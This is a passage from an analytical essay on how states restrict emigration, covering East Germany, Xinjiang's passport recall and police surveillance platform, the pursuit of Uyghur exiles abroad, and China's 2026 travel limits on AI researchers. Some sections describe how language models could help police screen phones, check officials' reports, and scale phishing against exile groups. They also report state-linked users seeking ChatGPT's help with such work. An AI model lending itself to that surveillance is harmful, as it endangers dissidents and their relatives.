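In 2003, Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim compared emigration and protest across the GDR's counties. They expected each departure to encourage protest by showing neighbours that others were unhappy too, but also to discourage it by taking away a friend or colleague with whom they might have protested. The results fitted an inverted U, in which protest rose with emigration up to a point and then fell. Schoppa instead expects a dip in the middle, but his scale measures how hard it is to leave, not how many people left.

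Emigration before the crisis seems to have helped the government. Lueders's *A Little Lift in the Iron Curtain* finds that the emigration wave after the 1983 reform reduced participation in the 1989 revolution, although new demand to leave offset part of the effect. By contrast, Steinert and Dworschak's *Political Imprisonment and Protest Mobilization* (2022) finds that counties with more political prisoners began to protest earlier in 1989.

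These comparisons between counties can't capture an effect that reached the whole country at once. People in Leipzig and in small towns heard about the same trains from Prague. The exodus could have weakened protest in the places that lost the most people while strengthening it in the country overall, so the county results don't refute Hirschman's later view.

Evidence from other countries is mixed. About a quarter of Sweden's population emigrated in the decades before the First World War, mostly to the United States. Severe frosts in the 1860s drove out the first emigrants, especially from places near a port, and later emigrants tended to follow them. Mounir Karadja and Erik Prawitz (2019) used this pattern to estimate emigration's political effects. Municipalities that lost more people for this reason later had larger labour movements, more strikers, higher turnout and more welfare spending,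 the opposite of the Italian pattern that Hirschman cited. The Swedish study is more convincing about cause and effect, because frost and distance to a port are less likely than poverty or politics to have affected voting directly.

Emily Sellars reaches a different conclusion about Mexico, where the chance to work in the United States gave peasants less reason to organise for land. According to Boston University's *Seminar Summary* of her talk, emigration dipped around 1929, and the return of migrants helped bring about land reform in the 1930s. One possible reason for the difference is that Swedish employers needed the workers who were leaving and so had to take those who remained more seriously, whereas Mexican landowners may have been glad to see discontented peasants go.

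Cuba's government has used departures to relieve pressure more than once. In 1980 it let about 125,000 people leave by boat from the port of Mariel, including several thousand current and former political prisoners and about 10,000 people who had crowded into the Peruvian embassy. It also organised mobs to beat and humiliate people who applied to leave. After a riot in Havana in 1994, it stopped preventing people from leaving on rafts, and more than 30,000 went. The government survived both crises, though nobody can know whether it would have done so without the departures.

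Counting leavers and protesters separately can also miss cases where people protest by leaving. Mueller, in *Escape from the GDR, 1961-1989*, argues that leaving together is often the only collective action open to ordinary people under such regimes, and the crowds in the Prague embassy fit that description. *Exit as Voice* (2025) similarly argues that leaving can be a way of speaking out when a state has made protest at home nearly impossible, as it was for Russians who left after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

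### Which autocracies restrict exit

V-Dem, a research project that compares political systems, rates 79 percent of today's autocracies as restricting their citizens' foreign travel to some degree, against 4 percent of democracies. Few close the border to everyone. Michel and colleagues find that about two-thirds of autocracies in recent years have used exit visas, no-travel lists, passport refusals or similar controls, which let them choose who leaves.

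*Understanding Emigration Policy Variation in Authoritarian Regimes* (Sitaula, 2025) uses data from 1946 to 2010 to examine why some autocracies restrict emigration more than others. Regimes restrict it more when they rely heavily on repression and less when they win support by sharing jobs and privileges. Restrictions also tend to be tighter where one leader holds most of the power. The effect of legitimacy, or how far a regime relies on people's belief in its right to rule, was less clear. If these patterns hold, emigration is hardest from the countries that people most need to leave.

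### What made this case favourable

East Germans had unusual advantages as emigrants. They spoke West Germany's language, and in a 2018 survey about two-thirds said they had had relatives or friends there before unification. West Germany treated them as its own citizens, so they needed neither a visa nor a successful asylum claim, and they could not be deported. The United States and China do not give each other's citizens these rights.

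West Germany also wanted East Germans to come. Its factories needed workers in the 1950s, and throughout the Cold War each arrival supported its claim to be the better Germany. It helped newcomers find housing and jobs, paid East Germany to release prisoners, and used loans to get it to let more people leave. A rival that merely tolerated migrants would have done much less.

The GDR was also unusually vulnerable because a democratic East Germany had little reason to exist beside a larger and richer German democracy. Poland and Hungary could hold free elections without calling into question their existence as separate countries. Hirschman called the GDR's disappearance the penalty for having suppressed exit and voice for so long. It is doubtful that allowing both earlier would have saved it, given how many people left when the border was open.

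The migration also put pressure on West Germany. About 344,000 people moved there in 1989, and many more followed in the first months of 1990. East German crowds chanted that if the Deutschmark came to them they would stay, and if it didn't they would go to it. The West German government, which wanted to slow the arrivals, offered a currency union in February, which took effect on 1 July. The two states united on 3 October 1990.

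## The Uyghurs: surveillance at the border and pursuit abroad

The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people of about 10 million from Xinjiang, in the far north-west of China. Since 2016 the Chinese government has made it hard for them to leave, and it has pursued many of those who did. Researchers call this pursuit transnational repression, meaning a state's action to silence, threaten or seize people living abroad. Uyghurs who leave China have no guarantee of safety like the one East Germans had in West Germany, which treated them as citizens and would not send them back.

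### The passport recall

In August 2015 the authorities in Xinjiang announced that residents could keep their passports. But in October 2016 police in the city of Shihezi told everyone registered there to hand in their passports for an "annual review", after which the police would keep them. Seven immigration offices elsewhere in Xinjiang confirmed the order by telephone, according to Human Rights Watch's *China* (2016). Anyone who wanted to travel now needed approval from a neighbourhood office and then from the police. Two officers said they had instructions for collecting passports but none for returning them.

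People applying for a new passport had to give the police a DNA sample, a voice recording, fingerprints and a 3D image. Asking to leave therefore gave the police more records they could use to watch the applicant. Chinese law lets officials seize a passport only from a party to a case, and only when the case requires it, so the recall had no legal basis.

Xinjiang's border had no gap like the one in Berlin before the Wall. Airlines and neighbouring countries ask for a passport, so the government closed almost every legal way out with very little effort by collecting passports. But a general recall stops traders and students as well as the people the police suspect. To tell them apart, the government needed to know much more about each person.

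### What the police platform recorded

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform, built by a state-owned military contractor, collects data on everyone in Xinjiang and flags people for officials to investigate. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the mobile app that officials use to send reports to the platform and receive orders from it, and Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse engineered it. Human Rights Watch published the results in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The researchers had no password and never connected to the central system, so they learned more about what officials had to record than about how the system used that information.

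The platform links its records through each person's national identity number. Some records come from cameras, checkpoints, housing estate gates, and devices that detect nearby phones and computers. Others cover electricity use, petrol stations and parcel deliveries. Officials visiting people at home add details such as blood type, height, religious practice, bank account and car colour.

The app lists 36 types of person for special attention, and several describe someone who has left or might leave. They include people who register to travel abroad, people who return, people who didn't mention their passport during a home visit, and people who suddenly sell everything and move away with their family. Another type covers anyone "linked to those abroad".

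When someone stayed abroad "too long", the platform assigned an official to question the traveller or the family. The app's questions covered which country the person had gone to, why, and whom they knew there. If the official questioned the traveller, they also had to search the traveller's phone for suspicious content, such as an unusual app or a virtual private network (VPN), which can get round internet censorship.

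Human Rights Watch (2020) analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture that gives the reasons for individual detentions. According to the list, the platform flagged one woman for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number. Human Rights Watch rang the number, and her sister answered. About a tenth of the entries mention terrorism or extremism, but none of these contains an allegation that the person took part in violence or planned it.

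In one week of June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious, according to a leaked police bulletin, the Xinjiang Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017). Officials sent 15,683 of them, almost two-thirds, to "education and training", the official term for the camps. Officials placed another 706 in criminal detention and 2,096 under preventive surveillance.

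Officials also used the platform to look for people who had already left. The Xinjiang Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 2* (2017) counts 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had taken a foreign nationality and applied for a Chinese visa, and 4,341 who had obtained documents from Chinese embassies and consulates. If officials could not rule out terrorism, they were to arrest anyone in the second group as soon as that person crossed the border. The bulletin orders similar checks on anyone from Xinjiang who later asked a consulate to replace their documents.

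Inkyfada's *China Cables* (2019) reports that China's government called the leaked documents "pure fabrication and fake news". James Mulvenon, a specialist in authenticating classified Chinese documents, told the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists that the leaked documents' format exactly matched that of genuine ones.

### How much of this was AI

The platform used AI to recognise faces and number plates, but much of the rest seems to have run on simple rules. For example, if the person driving a car was not its registered owner, the app prompted an official to investigate. Human Rights Watch could not establish whether the central system did anything more sophisticated.

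The surveillance relied mainly on human labor. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 officials to visit households regularly, and these visits supplied much of the platform's data. The platform also made many mistakes. According to the bulletin from the last week of June, some of the people flagged had died, moved away or used someone else's papers, and officials could not for the moment detain 5,508 of those flagged.

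Overworked officials also cut corners. One told Human Rights Watch that when the system lost track of a villager, he and his colleagues would ask whether the person had been working in the fields, and if the answer was yes, they recorded that everything was fine. Earlier, they had filled arrest quotas with drunks and people who argued with their neighbours.

Better AI would make several of these tasks easier. A language model can translate and summarise everything on a phone, including messages in Uyghur, which few Han Chinese officers can read. It could also compare an official's report with the villager's phone location and detect that nobody had been near the fields. Officials would then find it harder to get away with the carelessness that spared some people.

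AI would do less to reduce the cost of holding people, because camps need buildings and guards. It also would not correct errors that come from the rules themselves, since even a more accurate model can't separate the guilty from the innocent if the police never define guilt. Officials sent one man on the Aksu list to a camp because they could not eliminate suspicion of him.

The largest effect might be to let a government restrict exit more selectively. East Germany needed years to identify its determined opponents by seeing who kept applying to leave. A government with enough data might guess who they were much sooner. It could then return most people's passports and refuse them only to the people it most wanted to keep, and those who could travel would have less reason to object.

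### Short visits, with relatives as security

The authorities in Xinjiang have since moved some way towards selective control. Human Rights Watch (2025) interviewed 23 Uyghurs in nine countries, most of whom had visited Xinjiang or had relatives who had recently travelled. The authorities now let some people, mainly residents of Urumqi (the regional capital) and two other northern cities, go abroad for between a few days and several months, but most Uyghurs still cannot leave.

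Travellers must promise to avoid activists and not to criticise the government. Several families learned that only one member could travel at a time, and some travellers needed a guarantor, often an official, whom the authorities could punish if the traveller did not return. One woman met her child in a third country after eight years apart. She had permission for 15 days, and her child sent her back because the government might have seized the family's property and punished other relatives if she had stayed away.

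In the circle model, moving took a person further from a familiar language and home. Here the government adds a penalty that falls on somebody else, so it can keep control over people who leave without guarding foreign airports. A decree that Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) criticises has also given officials elsewhere in China more freedom to stop people leaving.

### Biometric borders in Europe and the United States

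Democracies are also building systems that record who leaves. The European Union's Entry/Exit System began in October 2025 and became fully operational in April 2026. In the United States, a rule in force since December 2025 lets border officers photograph all foreigners on departure as well as arrival. Both are meant to find visitors who stay longer than their visas allow.

| | Xinjiang | European Union | United States |
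|---|---|---|---|
| People covered | All residents | Non-EU citizens on short visits | Foreigners; citizens may decline the photograph |
| Biometric data | DNA, fingerprints, iris scans, voice, face | Face and four fingerprints | Face, and often fingerprints on arrival |
| Storage | No known limit | Usually three years, or five if no exit is on record | Up to 75 years for foreigners, 12 hours for citizens' photographs |
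| Permission needed to leave | Yes | No | Not normally |

Neither system exists to keep people in, but either could do so with little new equipment. A border system that recognises departing travellers can also check them against a list of people who may not leave. European border guards already check departing passengers, including EU citizens, against police databases, which can include alerts to stop a child at risk of abduction.

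The United States also has some of the legal powers to stop people leaving. It refuses passports to parents who owe more than $2,500 in child support, and a federal regulation allows officers to stop a foreigner whose departure would harm the national interest, for instance someone likely to reveal defence secrets. In practice, its exit controls are weakest at the land borders, where American officers check few of the people driving to Canada or Mexico.

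Travellers' protection is therefore mostly legal. European human rights law guarantees the right to leave any country, and people can challenge a restriction in court. The US Supreme Court held in 1958 that the freedom to travel is part of the liberty the Constitution protects, but in 1981 it let the government revoke a former intelligence officer's passport on grounds of national security. To stop many more people, a government would have to win that kind of argument repeatedly, or have courts that no longer required it to justify the restrictions. Xinjiang's passport recall broke Chinese law, but no court stopped it.

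### Forty men in Thailand and one in Morocco

Hundreds of Uyghurs tried to reach Turkey through south-east Asia. Thailand caught some of them and kept 40 men in immigration detention for 11 years. Trucks with taped-over windows left the detention centre in Bangkok at 2:14 a.m. on 27 February 2025. Human Rights Watch's *Thailand* (2025) traces the men to an unscheduled flight that landed in Kashgar, Xinjiang, that morning.

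The Thai police chief said China had promised in writing that the 40 Uyghur men Thailand deported there would be safe (Khaosod English, *Thailand Deports 40 Uyghurs to China Despite Human Rights Concerns*, 2025). The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called the deportation a violation of non-refoulement, the rule against returning anyone to a real risk of torture or other irreparable harm. He said the rule allows no exceptions (UN Human Rights Office, *UN Human Rights Chief deeply troubled by Thailand's deportation of Uyghurs*, 2025).

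Other countries had offered to take the men. A Thai deputy foreign minister said the deportation had helped Thailand avoid retaliation from China, according to *Collaboration and Resistance* (Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan, 2026), the annual report on transnational repression by the American organisation Freedom House. In the months after the deportation, China pledged money for Thai farming, car making and data industries.

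When Hungary let the East Germans through in 1989, it hoped to please West Germany, a richer partner that wanted them. Thailand had the opposite incentive with the Uyghur men, because its richer partner was China, the country they had fled.

Idris Hasan, whose official Chinese name is Yidiresi Aishan, had lived in Turkey since 2012 and worked there as a translator, documenting abuses in Xinjiang. In July 2021 he flew to Casablanca, where Moroccan police arrested him at the airport because Interpol had issued a notice at China's request. Interpol cancelled the notice the next month, but a Moroccan court still approved his extradition that December. He spent 43 months in detention before Morocco freed him on 12 February 2025. Two days later he landed in the United States, according to Amnesty International's *Morocco/Western Sahara*.

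### The legal tools and their limits

An extradition treaty commits a state to hand over people whom another state wants to prosecute, usually after a court has examined the request. Most treaties require the act to be a crime in both countries and exclude political offences, but the requesting state can get around both conditions by calling an exile a terrorist. China and Morocco have such a treaty, as the South China Morning Post reported, so cancelling the Interpol notice did not free Hasan.

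Two human rights groups then asked the UN Committee against Torture to step in. Morocco complied with the committee's request not to extradite Hasan, but kept him in prison while the committee considered the case, which took until July 2024. The MENA Rights Group's *UN Working Group declares detention of Uyghur asylum seeker in Morocco arbitrary* (2025) reports that another UN body later found no legal basis for holding him after Interpol withdrew its notice. It also describes a second case, in which Morocco acknowledged that it had no legal procedure for releasing people waiting for the committee's decision.

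An Interpol red notice is a request to police around the world to find someone and hold them for possible extradition. It isn't an arrest warrant, and each country decides what to do with it. Ted Bromund, an expert witness in Interpol cases, told ICIJ that China uses the notices "like a pin through a butterfly". Interpol's constitution bars the organisation from political, military, religious or racial matters, and people can ask an appeals commission to delete a notice, but a traveller may learn of it only when the police arrive.

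Interpol also has few people to catch abusive requests before it approves them. Its review team of 45 handles more than 10,000 red notices a year, roughly one per person every working day, as well as other kinds of alert. Even after Interpol added extra checks on Russia, it approved 90 percent of Russian requests. About half of the people who complained about Russian notices got them removed.

Deportation needs neither a treaty nor a criminal charge. The host country treats the exile as a foreigner without permission to stay, so the state that wants the exile back doesn't have to prove anything in court. Non-refoulement still applies, and an asylum claim should stop the process until it is decided. But an immigration office can move faster than a court, as it did in Bangkok, where the 40 men were on a plane within hours of leaving their cells.

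Cancelling a passport, or refusing to renew it, can make deportation easier. China stopped renewing passports for Uyghurs abroad after 2016. Someone without a valid passport may be unable to extend a residence permit, and then has no right to remain. The Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Weaponized Passports* says that some people resort to false documents, which gives the host country a further reason to arrest them. A state that has signed the 1951 Refugee Convention should issue travel papers to refugees staying there lawfully, and citizenship solves the problem permanently, but refugees depend on the host country for both.

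### Relatives at home

Most exiles are beyond the reach of these tools but have family in China. ICIJ and its partners interviewed 105 people whom the Chinese authorities had targeted abroad. Half said that police or state security officers had intimidated or interrogated their relatives, in some cases within hours of a protest. Supporters of the Communist Party had threatened or attacked 22 of them in their new countries. The journalists sought out people who had been targeted, so these figures don't describe exiles in general.

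The promise of a family visit can be as effective as a threat. China lets some Uyghurs abroad visit their families, but only after checking their behaviour. A teacher at a Uyghur language school abroad told Human Rights Watch that Chinese officials had warned at least two parents that sending their children to the school was an obstacle to visiting Xinjiang, and had refused some visas for the same reason. Many parents withdrew their children. The school, which had opened in 2014, had no pupils by January 2025 and closed. These families had found refuge abroad, but they lost a school that might have helped preserve their language.

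### What the counts include

Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan recorded 126 incidents of transnational repression in 2025 and 1,375 since 2014, by at least 54 governments. The incidents took place in 107 countries, according to Freedom House. The Jakarta Post (2026) reports that China was responsible for the most in 2025, followed by Vietnam and Russia.

Detentions (49) and unlawful deportations (48) made up 77 percent of the incidents in 2025, although assassinations get the most attention. Detaining or deporting someone normally requires the help of the host country's officials. Interpol notices played a part in at least 11 cases.

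The database covers only direct, physical incidents that its researchers can document. It leaves out spyware, online abuse and threats to relatives, which probably affect far more people. It usually omits immigration detention unless the host country deports the person or a foreign government asked for the arrest. It also omits deportations from the United States when nobody can find out what happened to the person afterward.

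### AI and the monitoring of exiles

The best evidence that governments use AI against exiles comes from companies that caught them. In February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts whose users were working on software to search foreign social media for calls to protest about human rights in China. The users claimed that their reports went to Chinese embassies and intelligence officers. In October 2025 the company described another user, apparently connected with the Chinese government, who wanted help with a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records and warn of trips by Uyghurs the police considered high-risk. OpenAI had no evidence that anyone had built the system.

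A February 2026 report describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to edit progress reports on a campaign against critics abroad. According to the progress reports, operators had posed as American immigration officials to frighten a dissident in the United States and had forged court papers to get a critic's social media account removed. ChatGPT's role was mostly clerical. But OpenAI can see only how people use its own products, and a police force can run an open model on its own computers without any company noticing.

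Some effective attacks need no AI. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported in April 2025 that hackers had sent malicious emails to senior members of the World Uyghur Congress, an exile organisation based in Munich. The emails seemed to come from a partner organisation and linked to a genuine Uyghur text editor that the hackers had altered to spy on its users. The malware was fairly simple, but the attack was convincing because the hackers knew the community and the software it used. A language model could make that kind of imitation much easier, and an operation that now targets a few leaders could target thousands of ordinary members.

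### How safe exiles are

Very few exiles are seized. The world has more than 40 million refugees, so 126 incidents in a year amount to about three per million. That count is certainly too low, and the risk is much higher for the small fraction who are prominent activists. Still, most people who escape a repressive government keep their freedom, though many stay quiet to do so. Some Uyghurs interviewed by Human Rights Watch said others had given up politics in the hope of seeing their families.

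Host governments have begun to respond. The United Kingdom made foreign interference a crime in 2023, and in 2024 Canada introduced a maximum sentence of life imprisonment for intimidating someone on behalf of a foreign state. The G7 countries promised in June 2025 to monitor the problem better. French police moved a Russian exile between safe houses until they could arrest the men suspected of plotting to kill him. These measures work best against agents in the host country, whose courts cannot protect an exile's relatives who are still in Xinjiang.

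Rivalry between powers also helps protect exiles. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, and it responded to the deportation by barring Thai officials from visiting. *Morocco Finally Frees Uyghur Dissident Idris Hasan* (Ingram, 2025) quotes an exiled Uyghur campaigner who says the British, Canadian and American embassies worked hard for Hasan's release. An AI power gains little by helping a rival pursue its critics, and it may gain some prestige by protecting them.

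But a country can return a rival's dissidents without meaning to help the rival. In 2025 American immigration officers detained Guan Heng, who had filmed the detention centres in Xinjiang, though he remained in the United States. The government deported dozens of asylum seekers to Iran, with which it has had hostile relations for decades, after letting Iranian consular staff visit people in detention to persuade them to go back. It was trying to remove migrants, largely regardless of their politics.

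Rivalry protects people less in the countries they have to pass through. Thailand and Morocco both had reasons to please China, and the exiles didn't want to settle in either. Hasan reached the United States because Morocco eventually let him fly there. Thirteen days later, Thailand deported the 40 men to China, although other countries had offered to take them in.

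## Limits on the travel of AI researchers

China's government restricts the travel of some AI researchers because it doesn't want to lose what they know, much as East German officials kept doctors and nurses from leaving. Since 15 September 2026, Order No. 841 of the State Council, China's cabinet, has given the government a new legal ground for restricting these researchers. The government also keeps many Uyghurs from travelling, but it does so because it distrusts them.

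### What Order No. 841 allows

Article 4 sets out three grounds for banning a Chinese citizen from leaving. The table follows the translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026).

| Ground | Who decides | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Detention for travel-document fraud or illegal border crossing | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the detention ends |
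| Unlawful activity abroad that endangers national security and interests | A central ministry or a provincial government | Six months to three years after the person returns |
| Breaking rules on export control, technology trade or similar matters in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another central ministry | No limit stated |

Song and Guan, of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, conclude that a ministry can use the technology ground only against someone who has broken a rule, and that a person's job or employer alone is not enough. CISTEC's *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), a note from a Japanese export-control body, reads Article 4 more broadly, as a clear basis for bans wherever national security may be at risk. Song and Guan's reading is closer to the wording. But the difference may matter little in practice, because the Exit and Entry Administration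 Law of 2013 already lets ministries stop a citizen from leaving if they may endanger national security, even if they have broken no rule.

A researcher could also break the rules without carrying anything across the border. Song and Guan warn companies that a conversation or remote access to a computer might count as a transfer of controlled technology. They advise a legal review before an employee joins a foreign competitor.

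Article 6 normally requires the ministry to give the person written notice of the facts, the reasons, the legal basis and the ways to challenge the ban. The ministry can withhold notice if giving it could affect national security, a criminal investigation or something similar. Since the technology ground for a ban is about security, ministries could probably use this exception in many technology cases. Hamamoto (2026) points out in *China Will Restrict Exit for Technology Cases from September 15* that a researcher might then learn of the ban only at the airport.

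Hamamoto, whose company sells export-control services, found no implementing rules and no reported ban under the technology ground as of 6 November 2026. This is weak evidence that ministries haven't used the ground, because they can keep a ban secret even from its target. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian told AFP that only actual cases will show outsiders how China applies the order (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). China's internet regulator has tried to reassure people that the rules target illegal cross-border activity, not ordinary travellers (ABC News, *China can block citizens from leaving over national security*, 2026).

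The order extends an already large system of exit bans. Nye and Sun (2026) report in *Beijing Entrenches Asymmetric Closed-Door Strategy* that 14 Chinese laws authorised such bans by 2023. Two further orders in April 2026 added exit bans as a penalty for breaching rules on supply chains and foreign sanctions.

### The travel approvals Bloomberg reported

China seems to have begun restricting travel by AI staff at private companies before the order took effect. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that some founders, researchers and executives, including people at Alibaba and the AI developer DeepSeek, needed official approval to go abroad. According to ThePrint's version of the report, *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026), officials chose them for their importance to the country and not just for their rank or employer. Some engineers previously had to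 report their trips but did not always have to wait for permission.

In September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026) notes that this was not a total ban, and that it was unclear whether it covered the families of everyone under restriction. Two of Bloomberg's sources said agencies had already told several specialists about the rule for relatives (InternetUA, *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям*, 2026). A researcher whose family has to stay behind has a strong reason to return, as Uyghur travellers do.

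The text of Order No. 841 is public, but all the information about these approvals comes from people Bloomberg did not name. The industry ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to Bloomberg's questions in May. Most other coverage repeats Bloomberg's reporting, so it adds no independent support.

The reports are plausible because China has long treated officials and managers of state companies this way. Nye and Sun describe internal rules that require these staff to hand in their passports and ask permission for each trip. But Order No. 841 can't be the legal basis for the approvals, because it creates no general approval system and Article 4 doesn't cover relatives who have broken no rule. It is also unclear how many people need approval or how often officials refuse it.

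### How the United States held Qian Xuesen

Qian Xuesen came from China to study in the United States in 1935 and became one of its leading rocket scientists. He helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and questioned German rocket engineers for the American military after the Second World War. In 1950 the government withdrew his security clearance, alleging that he had been a Communist, which he denied. After Qian decided to go back to China, customs officers seized his papers and immigration officers detained him for about two weeks.

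Immigration officials then ordered Qian's deportation as a Communist, while other officials forbade him to leave because of what he knew. He spent most of the next five years confined to the Los Angeles area. The US government also stopped more than a hundred other Chinese with technical training from leaving in the early 1950s. It let Qian go in 1955, while negotiating with China over Americans held there.

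Qian went on to lead China's missile programme. Dan Kimball, a senior Navy official who had argued against letting him leave, later called his treatment "the stupidest thing this country ever did". The five-year delay probably made some of Qian's secrets obsolete, but he still knew how to build and run a research programme, which was worth more to China than any particular design.

The United States still has the power to stop some foreigners from leaving. Hamamoto's comparison lists no American rule on the departure of people who hold important technology, but the federal regulation on departures that would harm the national interest also covers foreigners whose scientific training might help an enemy undermine American defences. They have a right to a hearing. The regulation doesn't apply to American citizens.

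### American limits on work and entry

The United States now relies more on controlling what people may do. In October 2022 it began requiring "US persons" to get a licence before supporting the development or production of advanced chips in China. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents anywhere, and anyone in the United States. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies at the time. Some companies told their American staff to stop serving Chinese customers within days. A year later the government exempted most people working for companies based in the United States or close partner countries.

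The rule doesn't stop an American from moving to Shanghai, but it still applies to them there. To escape it, they have to change jobs or give up their American status. Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese equipment maker AMEC, has resumed Chinese citizenship, though the rule may not have been his reason.

American law also treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign colleague as an export, even if both are in the same room in California. Under this "deemed export" rule, as Hamamoto explains, the technology counts as exported to the colleague's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A company may therefore need a licence before a Chinese engineer can work on a project that a British engineer can join without one. Permanent residents, recognised refugees and fundamental research are exempt. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models raised the same problem for foreign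 staff.

Chinese rules in force since July 2026 also restrict sending technical staff abroad, or training people across borders, in connection with prohibited exports, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*.

Visa rules determine which researchers can enter a country. Since 2020 the United States has barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that it believes help China's military. In May 2025 it announced that it would "aggressively" revoke Chinese students' visas, but a few months later President Trump said that 600,000 of them would be welcome. In September 2025 he imposed a $100,000 fee, initially for a year, on new petitions for the H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, if the worker is outside the country. In October 2025 China introduced a visa for young foreign graduates in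 science and technology that doesn't require an employer to sponsor them.

Of these rules, an exit ban most restricts a researcher who wants to leave a country, because it blocks every foreign option. Someone who can't enter the United States may still find a job in Canada or Britain, and someone who can't work on advanced chips can work on something else. Still, American visa rules can make leaving China much less valuable, because few other countries offer comparable work at the frontier of AI.

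### Where AI researchers train, work and stay

MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, studied researchers whose papers were accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2019 and 2022. It defined their country of origin as the country where they earned their first degree, and their country of work as the country where their employer had its headquarters.

| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 |
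|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% |
| First degree in the United States | 20% | 18% |
| Working for a Chinese institution | 11% | 28% |
| Working for an American institution | 59% | 42% |

China was training many more leading researchers and employing a larger share of them. The United States kept a much bigger lead among roughly the top 2 percent of authors, employing 57 percent of them in 2022 compared with China's 12 percent. The method counts someone at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing as working for an American institution, and it misses people at companies that publish little of their best work.

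Most Chinese researchers who build a career in the United States seem to stay. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace followed up 100 researchers in MacroPolo's 2019 data who had studied in China and then worked at American institutions, and found that 87 were still at American universities or companies in 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had earlier used a national survey to study people with American doctorates. It found that about 90 percent of Chinese citizens who had earned one in science or engineering between 2000 and 2015 were living in the United States in 2017. Both studies cover people who had already settled there, so neither study measures how many younger researchers no longer come.

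DeepSeek shows how much China can do with researchers who have never studied or worked abroad. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of 201 researchers who had contributed to the company's papers. More than half had studied and worked only in China, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. An exit ban on these researchers would protect expertise that China had developed largely by itself.

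### Whether the controls backfire

The main objection to travel limits is that ambitious people will leave before the limits reach them, or will never come back from abroad. The May report in ThePrint raises this possibility for Chinese engineers with global ambitions. Because officials reportedly choose whom to restrict by their importance, the controls also penalize success at home, so a young engineer might prefer to build a career elsewhere.

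Whether the controls would lose China more researchers than they keep depends on how many would otherwise leave and how many the controls deter from returning. Suppose the controls apply to 1,000 established researchers, 5 percent of whom would otherwise leave each year. The controls then keep 50 people a year. Suppose also that 1,000 younger researchers abroad decide each year whether to return, and 40 percent normally do. If the controls cut that share to 35 percent, China loses 50 returnees a year and gains nothing overall. If an established researcher is worth two returnees, the share would have to fall below 30 percent for the policy to cause a net loss.

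Travel controls immediately stop established researchers from leaving, while the loss from fewer researchers returning from abroad builds up over years. A government that expects the next few years to decide the AI race might accept that loss.

East Germany shows both effects. Fear that the border would soon close led more people to leave in the summer of 1961, and the Wall then kept most of the remaining professionals in. But unlike China, East Germany didn't depend on large numbers of its students going abroad and choosing to return.

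The controls on Chinese AI staff are too recent to have produced data on return rates. The American evidence concerns suspicion and visa limits, not exit bans. From 2018 to 2022 the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage in which it prosecuted several academics of Chinese descent. Researchers at Stanford found that departures of Chinese-born scientists from the United States rose by 75 percent after the campaign began, and two-thirds of those who left went to China. The pandemic and better funding in China may explain part of the increase. The computer scientist Song-Chun Zhu left Los Angeles for Beijing in 2020, and the Australian Institute of International Affairs attributes his move to generous funding and American suspicion.

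Visa limits can also move work abroad. The economist Britta Glennon found that when American multinationals couldn't get enough H-1B visas, they hired more people at their foreign offices, especially in Canada, India and China. The companies still got workers, but those workers were outside the United States, which would worry a government trying to keep knowledge at home.

Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, argues that incentives matter more than coercion for keeping talent (Nusca, 2026, *China restricts travel for top AI talent*). The evidence supports this for people who can still choose where to work. A travel ban probably does keep established researchers in China, though it can't make them do their best work.

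### What researchers can carry away or refuse to build

Leading AI researchers may be scarce enough to put pressure even on a large country, but a government can win them over without treating anyone else better. Other people benefit mainly if researchers use their position to spread knowledge or to refuse harmful work.

Researchers who carry knowledge to a rival can stop one AI pole from gaining a lead that nobody else can close, which could help prevent value lock-in. But they can just as easily take that knowledge to a more repressive government, and some of it may help people build weapons. Qian's return made China better able to resist the United States and also gave Mao's government missiles.

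Refusing to work on a project is most effective when many people can threaten to leave together. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the American military, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire, but other companies took over the work.

In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board brought back Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed. The threat was credible because Microsoft had offered them jobs, and the board reinstated him within days. But the employees used their power to restore their boss, and many had money at stake in a planned share sale, so it would be unwise to assume that researchers will use such power for the public.

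An exit ban makes it harder for researchers to refuse work because they can no longer leave for a foreign employer. They could still resign, but a government might punish them for it. The Soviet Union went further under Stalin and made imprisoned engineers design aircraft and weapons. One of them was Sergei Korolev, who later led the Soviet space programme. A state can get good technical work from people who cannot leave, at least when it can judge the results.

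AI that does research itself would weaken refusal further. If a company can replace a team with copies of a model, a strike by the team would do the company little harm. The people who still direct the models might have great power for a while, but there would be fewer of them to watch and win over.

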